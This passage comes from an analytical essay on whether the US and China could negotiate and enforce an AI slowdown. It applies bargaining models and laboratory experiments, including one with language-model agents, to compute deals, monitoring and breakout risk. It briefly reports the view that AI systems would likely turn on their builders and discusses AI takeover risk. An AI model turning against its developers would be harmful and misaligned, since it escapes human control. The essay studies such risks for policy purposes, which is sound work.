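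Under Plan A, if the United States broke the deal, China could carry out the penalty, destroying the American data centers and losing its own, or keep its data centers and race. Forethought thinks China might well choose to race, because the losses from carrying out the penalty would be certain, immediate and enormous. The penalty enforces itself only if China is convinced at that moment that a fast race would be worse.

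Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the penalty without human approval. Nobody would then have to decide whether to punish a breach, but until one happened, both governments would have to prefer, every day, to leave the system on. The draft treaty includes a promise not to retaliate, which is meant to make punishment less risky. But states would keep that promise, like the other terms, only if it suited them, and the state under attack would be the least likely to keep it.

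A penalty this severe is also useless for ordinary disagreements. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and both eventually accept a ban.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of contest with a procedure, and that neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without one. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness plus the penalty would already improve on the present situation. Under Plan A, then, the parties would keep making offers about each new technique after signing, with the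 threat of mutual destruction in the background.

### Keeping a lead instead

Some skeptics agree that a slowdown between rivals would need enforcement but doubt that the rivals could provide it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would still require each side to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. The project acknowledges in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems don't exist and that some core work hasn't begun. Yet its scenario goes from immature prototypes to a near-total count of the world's AI compute in about three years.

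If enforcement fails, the country that was ahead may regret having signed. Forethought points out that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and give it the published algorithms, so China would be much better placed to win a race if the agreement collapsed. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. Others give the lead more weight. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier AI development without stopping it, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

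Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and replies that the American lead is far too short to make AI safe. He thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The draft treaty estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

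Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would fall back on its lead and resume, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that AI will be far more dangerous to the country that has it than nuclear weapons are. Warheads very rarely go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. He also thinks a president could use superintelligence to end democracy at home. A country that won the race would be exposed to both dangers first.

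Skeptics may also suspect that a rival would sign and then cheat. The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10 percent in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain from signing even if its secret project failed, since the deal would slow America down. That gives China a good reason to sign, but doesn't show that it would gain by cheating. A trailing country that the deal keeps level with its rival stands to lose that parity if the rival discovers a covert project and starts racing again.

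Kokotajlo's group gives a deal like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The case for such a deal over keeping a lead depends mostly on how long the safety work takes. A country with a six-month lead could slow down alone, finish the work and still be first if the work took a few extra months, but not if it took ten years.

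## Whether the bargaining model fits negotiations over AI

In Shaked's game, a party without a deal gets nothing, whereas a country with a lead in AI could keep racing and so gives something up when it signs a limit. The game also assumes that a fixed list of parties divides a fixed sum, that they make offers in a set order and know one another's preferences, and that a deal requires everyone's consent and is final once accepted. AI negotiations would probably violate most of these assumptions. Some of the differences only change the numbers in the theorem, while others weaken or remove the threats it relies on.

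### The sum, the parties and the rules

The value the labs are dividing would change while they negotiated. Suppose a limit loses 5 percent of its value with each round of delay, because the labs meanwhile train models that a later limit can't undo. A lab with a discount factor δ of 0.9 then bargains as if its δ were 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. That is still above 1/2, the threshold for three labs, so the theorem holds.

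Whether the labs can divide the sum matters more. To punish lab 1, the others must be able to shift value from lab 1 to a lab that refused its offer, which they can do with chip allotments or money. If the labs are negotiating only a single cap for everyone, they split into those who want it looser and those who want it tighter. The talks then start to resemble a two-party bargain, where such threats fail. Adding side payments would make the threats work again.

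Requiring unanimous consent is realistic if each lab will slow down only when the others do. But if labs 2 and 3 are frightened enough to limit themselves without lab 1, lab 1 can refuse every offer and race against two slower rivals. If racing on these terms is worth half the sum being divided to lab 1, no punishment during the talks can leave it with less than half.

Shaked's theorem doesn't apply to two parties, so it wouldn't cover a negotiation in which Washington and Beijing represent all their companies. Adding a fourth lab to a negotiation among three would lower the patience the theorem requires, but it would also add another party that could veto a deal and would want a share of the sum.

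The order of offers matters least, since Ray's version of the theorem doesn't have the parties make offers in a fixed rotation. The labs would still have to know when a proposal had failed, which may be unclear when a draft circulates for months.

### Racing between offers

Labs would keep training models during the talks, and each could decide how hard to race based on how the talks were going. Busch and Wen modeled this kind of situation with two parties who bargain over how to divide a benefit worth 1 in every round. After each rejected offer, both parties choose actions that together determine what each gets in that round. The party that rejected the offer then makes the next one. Once they agree on a division, it binds them permanently.

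Suppose the parties are two labs that can either race or hold back between offers. In one of Busch and Wen's examples, the payoffs for a round without a deal would be:

| | Lab 2 holds back | Lab 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 holds back | 0.4 each | lab 1 gets −0.2, lab 2 gets 0.6 |
| Lab 1 races | lab 1 gets 0.6, lab 2 gets −0.2 | 0 each |

If both labs race after every rejection, the outcome is Rubinstein's. With δ = 0.9, lab 1 proposes first and gets 0.526.

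Another equilibrium is worse for lab 1. Whenever lab 2 rejects an offer, lab 1 holds back for that round while lab 2 races. Lab 2 gets 0.6 for the round, so it rejects offers that it would otherwise accept. Lab 1 loses 0.2 by holding back, and lab 2 compensates it for this in its next offer. Lab 1's share falls to 0.6/(1 + δ), or about 0.316. If lab 2 fails to compensate lab 1, the labs switch to the equilibrium in which both race after a rejection, which is worse for lab 2.

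Unlike in Rubinstein's game, each lab now has a better and a worse continuation, so the labs can punish a deviant offer by switching to the continuation that is worse for the lab that made it. Busch and Wen prove that sufficiently patient parties can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its worst equilibrium payoff. With the payoffs in the table, very patient labs can sustain any division that gives each more than 0.3. They can also sustain some outcomes in which agreement is delayed, even though both know everything about the game.

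This depends on how much a lab loses by holding back alone. In a second example from the same paper, a lab that races alone gets 0.9 and the other gets −1.1. Lab 2 would have to make up for lab 1's loss of 1.1 out of its own gain of 0.9, so it can't make holding back worthwhile for lab 1. Both labs race after every rejection, the outcome is again Rubinstein's, and no deviant offer leads to punishment. Two labs that each fear falling behind even briefly are probably closer to this second case.

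Busch and Wen also assume that each party sees what the other does between offers. Lab 2 can't reward lab 1 for holding back if lab 1 might be training a model in secret, and this problem would continue after the labs signed an agreement.

### How much a punishment can take away

Busch and Wen's results cover two parties. An invented example with three labs illustrates how racing affects Shaked's theorem. A limit would be worth 1 per round to the labs combined, and each lab can secure 0.2 per round by racing, whatever the others do.

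The harshest deal the others can now impose on a greedy lab gives it 0.2, because it would refuse anything less and keep racing. Together the three labs can secure 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to bargain over. No lab can get more than 0.6, so the split that gives 98 percent to lab 3 is impossible.

Patience matters just as it did before. Suppose a lab rejects an offer and expects a share x from the next round on. It gets 0.2 from racing in the current round and x in every later round. Averaged over time, with later rounds discounted, this is worth

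(1 − δ) × 0.2 + δx = 0.2 + δ(x − 0.2).

Delay therefore discounts only the part of the share above 0.2. A greedy proposer keeps more than 0.2 for itself, so the other two labs split less than 0.4 on top of what they can secure by racing. At least one of them gets less than 0.2 of this surplus. By rejecting, it can get the whole surplus one round later, and it is sure to prefer this if

0.4δ ≥ 0.2,

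which again means a δ of at least 1/2.

Suppose the labs have a δ of 0.9 and expect equal thirds, but lab 1 asks for 0.35 and offers the others 0.325 each. If a rejection only led back to equal thirds, it would be worth 0.32 to lab 2, so lab 2 would accept. With the punishment, lab 2 gets 0.2 for one round and 0.6 from then on, a discounted average of 0.56, so it rejects. Lab 1 ends up with 0.2 instead of a third. The threat still works, but lab 1 loses 40 percent of its share, whereas it would have lost everything in Shaked's original game.

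The threat is weaker against a leader. If lab 1 could secure 0.5 by racing and the others 0.2 each, the surplus would be only 0.1. If lab 1 expected 0.55 from the deal, it would then risk 0.05 by making a greedy offer.

The surplus also depends on how dangerous the race is. In the earlier two-firm example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms gain nothing from a deal when the yearly risk is 3 percent. At 25 percent they would slow down even without a deal, so the threat to keep racing during the talks is not credible. The threats would matter most at risks in between, such as 10 percent, where about a third of the value of pacing is open to bargaining.

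### Why patient parties may hold out

Patience helps labs punish greedy offers, but it also prolongs the standoff in Fearon's model, where two states disagree over which of two deals to accept and each waits for the other to give in.

The same patience makes the deal easier to keep. Let r be the rate at which the states discount the future, and Δ the time it takes to detect and answer a violation. A state that gets z a year from the deal, a a year while it cheats undetected, and −c a year once cooperation has ended will comply if

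rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose a state gets 0 from the worse deal, 1 from the better one, 10 from cheating and −5 from noncooperation. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the worse-off state complies as long as the other side can respond to cheating within about four years. In the slowest equilibrium, the states take one year on average to agree. At a 5 percent rate, the response limit rises to about eight years, but the average time to agree doubles to two years.

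Faster detection doesn't involve this trade-off. It makes a deal easier to keep, and the detection time, Δ, doesn't appear in Fearon's formula for the expected delay. Better monitoring can still prolong the talks in one case, when it makes a second deal enforceable and so gives the states something to argue about.

A temporary deal is also quicker to reach. If the gains from cooperation will end on a known date, holding out for better terms uses up a larger share of them. Labs might therefore agree faster on a two-year pause than on permanent rules for dividing compute. As a rough comparison, Fearon notes that border disputes, where a settlement would last indefinitely, often stay deadlocked for a very long time. He doesn't claim to have tested the effect of patience systematically.

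Negotiators can usually propose compromises, whereas the states in Fearon's model choose between only two deals. Standard two-party models, such as Rubinstein's, predict immediate agreement when the parties know each other's preferences and can offer any division. Long standoffs are possible in these models when each party is unsure what the other would accept.

The history of arms control fits the view that states bargain hard once they can enforce a deal. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused inspections, and the United States made arms proposals mostly to sway public opinion. Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles. According to Fearon, disagreement over which missiles to count and at what levels then became the main obstacle to the 1972 SALT I agreement, more than fear of cheating. But states seldom negotiate seriously over deals they expect they can't enforce, so a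 study of actual negotiations will tend to make enforcement look easier than it is.

### When one side expects to be stronger later

Labs that accept a limit today may want to reopen it in three years if one of them has become much stronger. Shaked's game ends when the parties accept, so they can't reopen the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the prospect of such a shift in power can make any deal impossible, even if both sides know everything about each other and fighting would leave both worse off.

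In Powell's setup, each side can use force to lock in an expected share of all future benefits, at the cost of destroying some of them. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the two sides can lock in, and B the total value of the benefits. If side 1 is growing stronger, conflict follows when

δM₁(next round) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how much power shifts in one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two parties save by not fighting.

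A state could lock in a share by racing all-out to build a decisive AI system. Suppose two states share benefits of 1 a round and have a discount factor δ of 0.9, so the benefits are worth 10 in total. State 2 is ahead and would win a race with a probability of 0.7. The race would destroy 20 percent of the total value, so state 2 can lock in an expected 0.7 × 8, or 5.6, by racing now. But state 1 is building chip factories, and by the next round it would have the 0.7 chance of winning.

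To keep state 2 from racing, state 1 can offer it the entire benefit this round, worth 1, and promise it large shares later. But from the next round on, state 1 will be able to lock in 5.6, so it won't honor any promise that leaves it with less. It can credibly promise state 2 at most 4.4, worth 3.96 today. The whole package is worth 4.96 to state 2, less than the 5.6 it would get by racing, so it races. If state 1's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, state 1 could credibly offer a package worth 6.4, and a deal would be possible.

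Punishing deviant offers can't help when power shifts this fast, because no offer is good enough to be worth protecting. It could help only if the shift were smaller or slower. An AI limit could itself shrink or slow the shift if it froze both states' capabilities, but not if one state could keep stockpiling chips to use once the limit ended.

Compute is also both a prize in the talks and a source of power in the next round. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which territory plays this double role. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, one state keeps demanding a little more and the other keeps giving way, without a war. Fighting can break out if a small concession, such as control of a mountain pass, shifts the balance abruptly. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, fighting is certain only if the chance of victory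 jumps by at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d is 20 percent. A few thousand extra chips would normally be a small concession, but they would be a large one if they let a lab automate its own research.

### What the parties don't know about each other

A lab knows more about its unreleased models than its rivals do, so the rivals can only estimate what it would gain by racing. Powell describes the resulting choice of what to offer as a trade-off between risk and return, since a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the party making it.

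Suppose lab 1 makes a final offer to a single rival on how to divide a total of 1. If they race, lab 1 gets 0.2 and the rival gets either 0.2 or 0.4. Lab 1 thinks the lower figure is 80 percent likely. If lab 1 offers 0.4, the rival accepts in either case and lab 1 keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the rival accepts and gets 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.68. Lab 1 therefore makes the low offer and takes a 20 percent chance of a race, which would leave both labs worse off than some deal they could have made.

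Private information also makes it harder to decide whom to punish. If lab 1 asks for more than an equal share, it may be greedy, or it may have a strong model in reserve and be asking for little more than it could get by racing. Every lab has a reason to claim that it has such a model. Private information makes the punishment milder as well. In the three-lab example, suppose the others can't rule out that a lab could secure 0.3 by racing. An offer that both punished labs are sure to accept must then leave each of them 0.3, so the reward for rejecting a greedy offer falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

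A lab can show its strength by holding out, because a strong lab loses less by waiting than a weak one does. In one version of Fearon's model, each state knows only its own loss from going without a deal, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a state with a loss of 2 concedes at once, while one with a loss of 1.5 will wait up to about four years. On average, the first concession comes after about three years.

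Sharing information about capabilities would shorten such standoffs, but it doesn't guarantee a deal. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims and concluding that it couldn't accept them. Two labs that opened their records to each other might likewise discover that power was about to shift too fast for any agreement.

### Signs that threats were at work

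Each of these explanations predicts something different about what follows a rejected offer.

| What drives the talks | What follows a rejected offer |
|---|---|
| Punishment of deviant offers | Terms turn sharply against the lab that made the offer and in favor of a lab that refused it |
| Holding out | Both sides repeat their demands until one concedes |
| Private information | The same lab comes back with a better offer |
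| Shifting power | Terms follow changes in chips or capabilities, whoever made the last offer |
| No memory of past offers | Terms depend only on whose turn it is to propose |

The strongest evidence of punishment would be a lab refusing an offer that was better for it than returning to the expected deal, like the 0.325 in the three-lab example. A lab that expected only equal thirds after a rejection would have accepted that offer. If the next draft gave the refusing lab more than its usual share, and the third lab accepted a cut despite having done nothing wrong, punishment would be the natural explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if nobody had learned anything new about the labs' models between the two drafts.

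Long delays would be weak evidence for the bargaining model, because several of these explanations predict them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American negotiators' authority expired. Fearon quotes a historian who thought the Americans had held out until they were sure that nobody would concede more, which can happen without anyone punishing an offer.

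Quick agreement would be weak evidence that the bargaining model fits. If the threats work perfectly, no lab makes a deviant offer and nobody carries out a punishment, so the talks look the same as if the labs had settled on an obvious division. The evidence would then have to come from what the negotiators believed. In June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." The memo shows that Dulles was holding out. In a comparable memo from an AI negotiation, a lab's negotiator would have to warn that if the lab asked for more than its expected share, the others would turn to a deal that favored one of its rivals.

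## Whether people at the table punish deviant offers

In laboratory bargaining games, people whose offers fail usually get much less in the next round. Shaked's theorem also requires that people refuse greedy offers because they expect a reward for refusing, and that they be able to punish someone who has a veto.

Most of the experiments use Baron and Ferejohn's legislative bargaining game, in which a randomly chosen player proposes and a majority decides. Students play for small sums, usually about 15 times, with changing partners or new identity numbers so that nobody can punish a player for what they did in an earlier game.

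### Majority rule

In another paper titled *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) ran an experiment in which groups of five divided $25. Each rejection shrank the sum by 20 percent. The stationary prediction, which assumes that players ignore past offers, is that the proposer keeps $17, offers $4 each to two others and gives the last two nothing. The groups accepted 53 of 55 first proposals, close to the predicted 100 percent. But even in the last five games, proposers asked for only $9 to $10 on average.

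Voters cared mostly about their own shares. They refused all 66 offers below $4 and accepted 113 of 118 offers of $5 or more, and the amount the proposer kept made little difference. In a follow-up, a graduate student with secret instructions proposed three times to keep $15, give two people $5 each and leave the other two with nothing. All three proposals passed. If the groups had been enforcing an equal split with the threats in Baron and Ferejohn's proof, a majority would have voted these proposals down. The proof doesn't strictly cover this game, though, because with five members it requires a δ above 7/8, and the experiment used 0.8.

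*The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining* (Baranski and Haas, 2022) reports a better test, in which delay cost nothing. The 186 participants were split into groups of three, and each group divided $30. Some groups couldn't communicate, some could chat before each proposal, and some could also chat before voting. Everyone saw who had proposed what earlier in the same game. The stationary prediction is that the proposer keeps $20 and gives $10 to one other person.

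| | No chat | Chat before proposals | Chat before proposals and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups agreeing in the first round | 75% | 79% | 85% |
| Average kept by the proposer | $14.60 | $15.40 | $14.80 |
| Next offer to the failed proposer | $5.20 | $1.45 | $1.47 |
| Next offer to each previous voter | $10.33 | $12.64 | $13.14 |

After an offer failed, the next proposer usually offered more to the other voter than to the failed proposer. If people ignored past offers, the two would receive the same amount on average. The actual gap was about $5 without chat, where it is only borderline significant, and more than $11 with chat.

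Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, found the same retaliation against failed proposers when they pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments of this type through 2018. The next proposers also punished people who had supported the failed offer. Baranski and Morton note at least one exception, a 2005 experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli that found no retaliation against failed proposers. It used groups of three, and the sum to be divided either halved after each rejection or didn't shrink. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, report that first proposals failed more often in the version where the sum didn't shrink.

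Baranski and Morton suggest that proposers may keep less than the stationary prediction because they expect retaliation, but inexperience could also explain this. In Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer's first experiment, proposers who shut out two people asked for about $10, although voting patterns implied that asking for $15 would have earned them $13.38 on average. When the follow-up ran for 25 games instead of 15, the average demand rose to about $12 by the end, so some of the early restraint was probably due to people not yet knowing what they could get.

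### What talking changes

Letting players chat helps proposers, at least under majority rule. In experiments by Agranov and Tergiman (2014) with groups of five, and by Baranski and Kagel (2015) with groups of three, voters used private messages to ask for a place in the deal and urge the proposer to leave out someone else. This competition reduced what proposers had to offer for a vote. Proposers' shares rose toward the stationary prediction, though in Agranov and Tergiman's groups the median share was still below it in the last game.

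Baranski and Haas found a smaller effect on proposers' shares. When people could chat before proposals, 36 percent of agreements were close to the predicted $20–$10 split, compared with 10 percent without chat. But groups that could chat retaliated more harshly after a rejection than groups that couldn't. An outcome close to the stationary prediction is therefore not evidence that people ignore past offers.

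The chat logs include the kind of plan the theorem requires. Voters privately discussed a future coalition in 27 percent of cases. One example in the coding guide is "The proposer is giving us too little, let's reject and divide ourselves". But people often broke these promises, and in Baranski and Kagel's experiment, only a quarter of the deals to block a proposer and exclude that person from the next round came about.

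If a deal needed everyone's consent, voters wouldn't have to compete for a place in it, so the proposer might lose the advantage that chat gives. Voters could still privately promise to reject an offer.

### Strategy or resentment

A person may refuse a greedy offer because the next one will probably be better, as lab 2 does in Shaked's equilibrium, or out of anger, even if refusing means a loss. An observer can't tell which from a single rejection.

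Games with no next round can separate resentment at a low offer from hope for a better one. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer note that responders consistently refuse offers below 30 to 40 percent of the total. These responders can't be hoping for a better offer, so resentment is enough to explain their refusals.

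In two-person experiments by Ochs and Roth (1989), people often turned down an offer and then, in the next round, proposed a split that gave themselves less than they had just refused. Someone refusing strategically would have asked for more than the rejected offer.

Kim's *One Bite at the Apple* (2022) separated retaliation from self-interest by letting each person propose only once per game. In groups of three under majority rule, someone whose offer has failed can't propose again and has little to gain by waiting, so that person should accept a small share. A selfish second proposer should therefore make a deal with them. But when second proposers made a deal with just one other person, they left out the failed proposer 83 percent of the time.

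Proposers did understand whose vote was cheap. Kim ran a control version in which chance barred one member from proposing, so that member's vote was as cheap as a deviant's, but the member had done nothing to offend anyone. Proposers left out the barred member only 44 percent of the time, and they offered barred members about 61 tokens, compared with 66 for other partners. At two cents a token, the difference was about 12 cents in a game worth $3.

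This points to retaliation at the punisher's own expense, although the main comparison rests on only about 35 second-round proposals. Personal resentment doesn't fully explain the retaliation. In 12 of the 30 cases where a second proposer shut out the failed proposer, the failed offer had given the second proposer more than it gave the third person. Some people may have felt that a failed proposer deserved nothing, even if the failed offer had favored them.

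Retaliation can also create the reward that the theorem relies on. Take the groups in Baranski and Haas's experiment that could chat before proposals, and suppose a voter rejects an offer. Chance then picks the next proposer, and each person is equally likely to be chosen. If the next proposal passes, the voter gets about:

- $15.40 as the new proposer,
- $12.64 if the other voter proposes,
- $7.30 if the failed proposer gets another turn and splits what is left evenly between the voters.

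A voter who refuses an offer can expect an average of about $11.80 from the next round, compared with $10 if people ignored past offers. The failed proposer can expect only about $6.10. A completely selfish voter would therefore refuse an offer of $11, because someone else's grudge will probably make the next round worth more. In the theorem's harshest version, the refuser would expect the whole $30.

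### When everyone must agree

These punishments work easily under majority rule because the next proposer needs only one other vote and can give the offender nothing. But if an AI limit takes effect only when every lab accepts it, the offender can veto a proposal that punishes it.

Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in an experiment with 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. Each rejection shrank the sum by 10 percent. First-round proposals passed 87 percent of the time under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Unanimity requires an extra yes vote, but individual voters were also more likely to refuse under it. The stationary prediction is that a voter will accept about 30 percent of the sum, but voters refused 48 percent of offers at this level under majority rule and 64 percent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg think voters refused less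 often under majority rule because they risked getting nothing from the next deal, a risk that a veto removes.

Refusers gained very little, though. In the 22 cases where a refusal under unanimity counted, they turned down an average of 28 percent of the sum and were then offered an average of 32 percent. Because the sum had shrunk by a tenth, the new offer was worth only 28.8 percent of the original sum.

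Unanimity also limits how harsh the punishment can be. Shaked's strategies can leave an offender with nothing, but the students vetoed every offer below about 30 percent. Offers above 31 percent usually passed. If a new proposal must give 32 percent to each of the two people it punishes, the person who refused the greedy offer gets at most 36 percent, worth 32.4 percent of the original sum after the delay. That person would therefore gain less than half a percentage point by refusing an offer of 32 percent.

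If people used Shaked's threats to enforce equal thirds, they would refuse even 32 percent, although waiting a round for equal thirds is worth only 30 percent now. About 90 percent of Miller and Vanberg's voters accepted offers above 31 percent under either rule. Those offers include equal thirds, so the figure doesn't show how often voters accepted 32 percent, but there is no sign of such threats in it.

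The few people who blocked agreements in Kim's experiment don't look like strategic punishers. Groups agreed without delay 87 percent of the time under majority rule. When agreement had to be unanimous, groups of three did so 72 percent of the time and groups of seven 63 percent. Under that rule, four people caused 21 of the 68 delays in the groups of three, and two of the 56 people in the groups of seven caused 14 of the 44 delays there. One man refused every proposal except his own and earned less than anyone else in the experiment.

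More parties could therefore make a deal harder to reach, even though the theorem requires less patience from larger groups. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) also found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules.

### Negotiations among AI agents

Labs or governments might let AI agents draft offers or advise on them. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one language model represent three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One agent asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

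The main experiment consisted of 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, in which a single no vote blocked an offer. Ali ran each game twice, with and without showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. The agent that stood to lose from the proposer's favorite plan always asked for one that would benefit everyone. It vetoed all 83 offers that would have reduced its group's points, and all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. In 16 of those 37, the proposer had ignored the requested plan and chosen another that was better for its own group.

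A resentful voter might have refused some of those 16 offers, but the screening and instructions selected for agents that vote according to their own payoffs. Ali had required the model beforehand to reject every losing offer in a set of test votes and to get at least 23 of 24 decisions right. The experiment also had no later round in which to reward a refusal or punish the proposer, so it can't show whether AI agents use the theorem's threats.

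Agents would need several rounds and a record of past offers to threaten to punish deviant offers. They have both in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), where they vote after seeing the completed rounds. However, the voting prompt includes an instruction to consider whether they could still get a better deal, and from whom. Agents that reject an offer in the hope of a reward may just be following that instruction.

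In a separate set of games with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules when the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left some group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the weakest group but usually prevented a deal.

### From students to labs and states

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer acknowledge that students are probably less sophisticated than experienced politicians, play for trivial sums and have no expert staff. A student can punish someone at a cost of 12 cents, but a lab that refused a good offer out of anger might give up billions of dollars or prolong a dangerous race, and its board would probably object.

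Organizations can still retaliate. Baranski and Morton cite an experiment by Bradfield and Kagel in which teams bargained instead of individuals, and the teams discussed retaliation and acted on it. Unlike the students in the experiments, labs and states know one another and will meet again, so they have a reason to build a reputation for punishing greedy offers. The experiments could therefore understate strategic punishment among real negotiators, even if they overstate punishment from anger.

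Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer note that parties in coalition governments share ministries more evenly than Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, much as students in the laboratory do with money. But these parties have other reasons to share, such as having to work together again.

The students' game also has a clear standard of fairness, because everyone can see that a third of $30 is $10. Labs with different numbers of chips would lack such a standard, so each could sincerely resent an offer that the others thought generous. But complexity may also make offers more equal. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that proposers moved toward equal splits as the rules made it harder to tell who was in a weak position. Labs that couldn't judge one another's strength might do the same, but a lab with far more chips than its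 rivals would know that it was strong.

Real talks also lack the fixed rounds of most experiments. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let groups of three make offers and vote whenever they liked. According to Ali's summary of the experiment, requiring unanimity could still delay agreement. Giving every lab a veto would probably slow real talks too, whether or not anyone punished a greedy offer.

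## Whether a violation can be seen and answered in time

In the bargaining experiments, the next proposer could respond to a greedy offer right away. If a lab trains a model in secret, the other parties have to find out first and then make up for the progress the lab has already made.

Every threat in the compliance stage depends on how quickly the other parties can detect a violation and respond to it. The threat of renewed racing deters a breakout because the violator would lose something in every later round. But if one round of secret progress gave the violator a lead that nobody could close, those losses would never come. The response window is the time before a violation becomes decisive, and the other parties have to both detect the violation and respond within it.

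In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, the longest lag that still allows pacing is constant over time. Gan, by contrast, examined a window that shrinks while everyone keeps the agreement.

### How fast a follower catches up

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research, which depends on its compute, and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between the two countries each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

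Suppose the leader stops. At its initial speed the follower would draw level in six months, but much of that speed comes from diffusion, which fades. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, catching up takes

L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

months, where L is its lag in months and u is the ratio of diffusion to its own research at the moment the leader stops. With a lag of 6 and a u of 3.9, the follower needs 12 months. If it relied almost entirely on its own research, it would need only about 6. For the same lag, a follower that mostly copies therefore leaves a paused leader more time.

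Gan inferred the amount of diffusion from two AI Futures Project forecasts, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, rather than measuring it. In the full model, where progress speeds up as AI helps with research, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Suppose both countries agree to a 36-month pause, during which they stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development and the leader finds out before the follower has caught up, the leader resumes too and they are back in a race. If the leader finds out later, the breakout has succeeded. The window for detecting a breakout by the follower is therefore the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time at zero in the main example. For a breakout by the leader, Gan assumes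 a fixed window of 12 months.

In the example, each country gets K = 2.5 if both keep the pause, T = 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and Q = 1 in a race. A country that keeps pausing while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. Let m be the number of findings a month that inspectors would make on average if someone were cheating. Within a window of w months, they catch the cheater with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

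m ≥ (1/w) × ln[(T − Q)/(K − Q)].

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need an m of about 0.032, which gives inspectors only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. That chance is enough to deter a breakout because a country that fails loses 1.5, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7.

But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If the governments wanted to cut that to 10 percent, they would need about six times as much monitoring, and in this example they wouldn't pay for it. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither accepts an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this ceiling gives the critical window:

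0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

When the window is shorter than this, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the window is long enough, as in the repeated game. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by racing from the start than by pausing, which yields 0.6, or 1 if inspectors catch the rival in time.

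### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Compute keeps growing while both countries comply. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A follower that breaks out in month 24 starts from the same capability as one that breaks out on the first day, and it faces the same stationary leader. But it has 16 times as much compute, so its research runs four times as fast.

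| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical 6.89 months. A race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The capability gap between them stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

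The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
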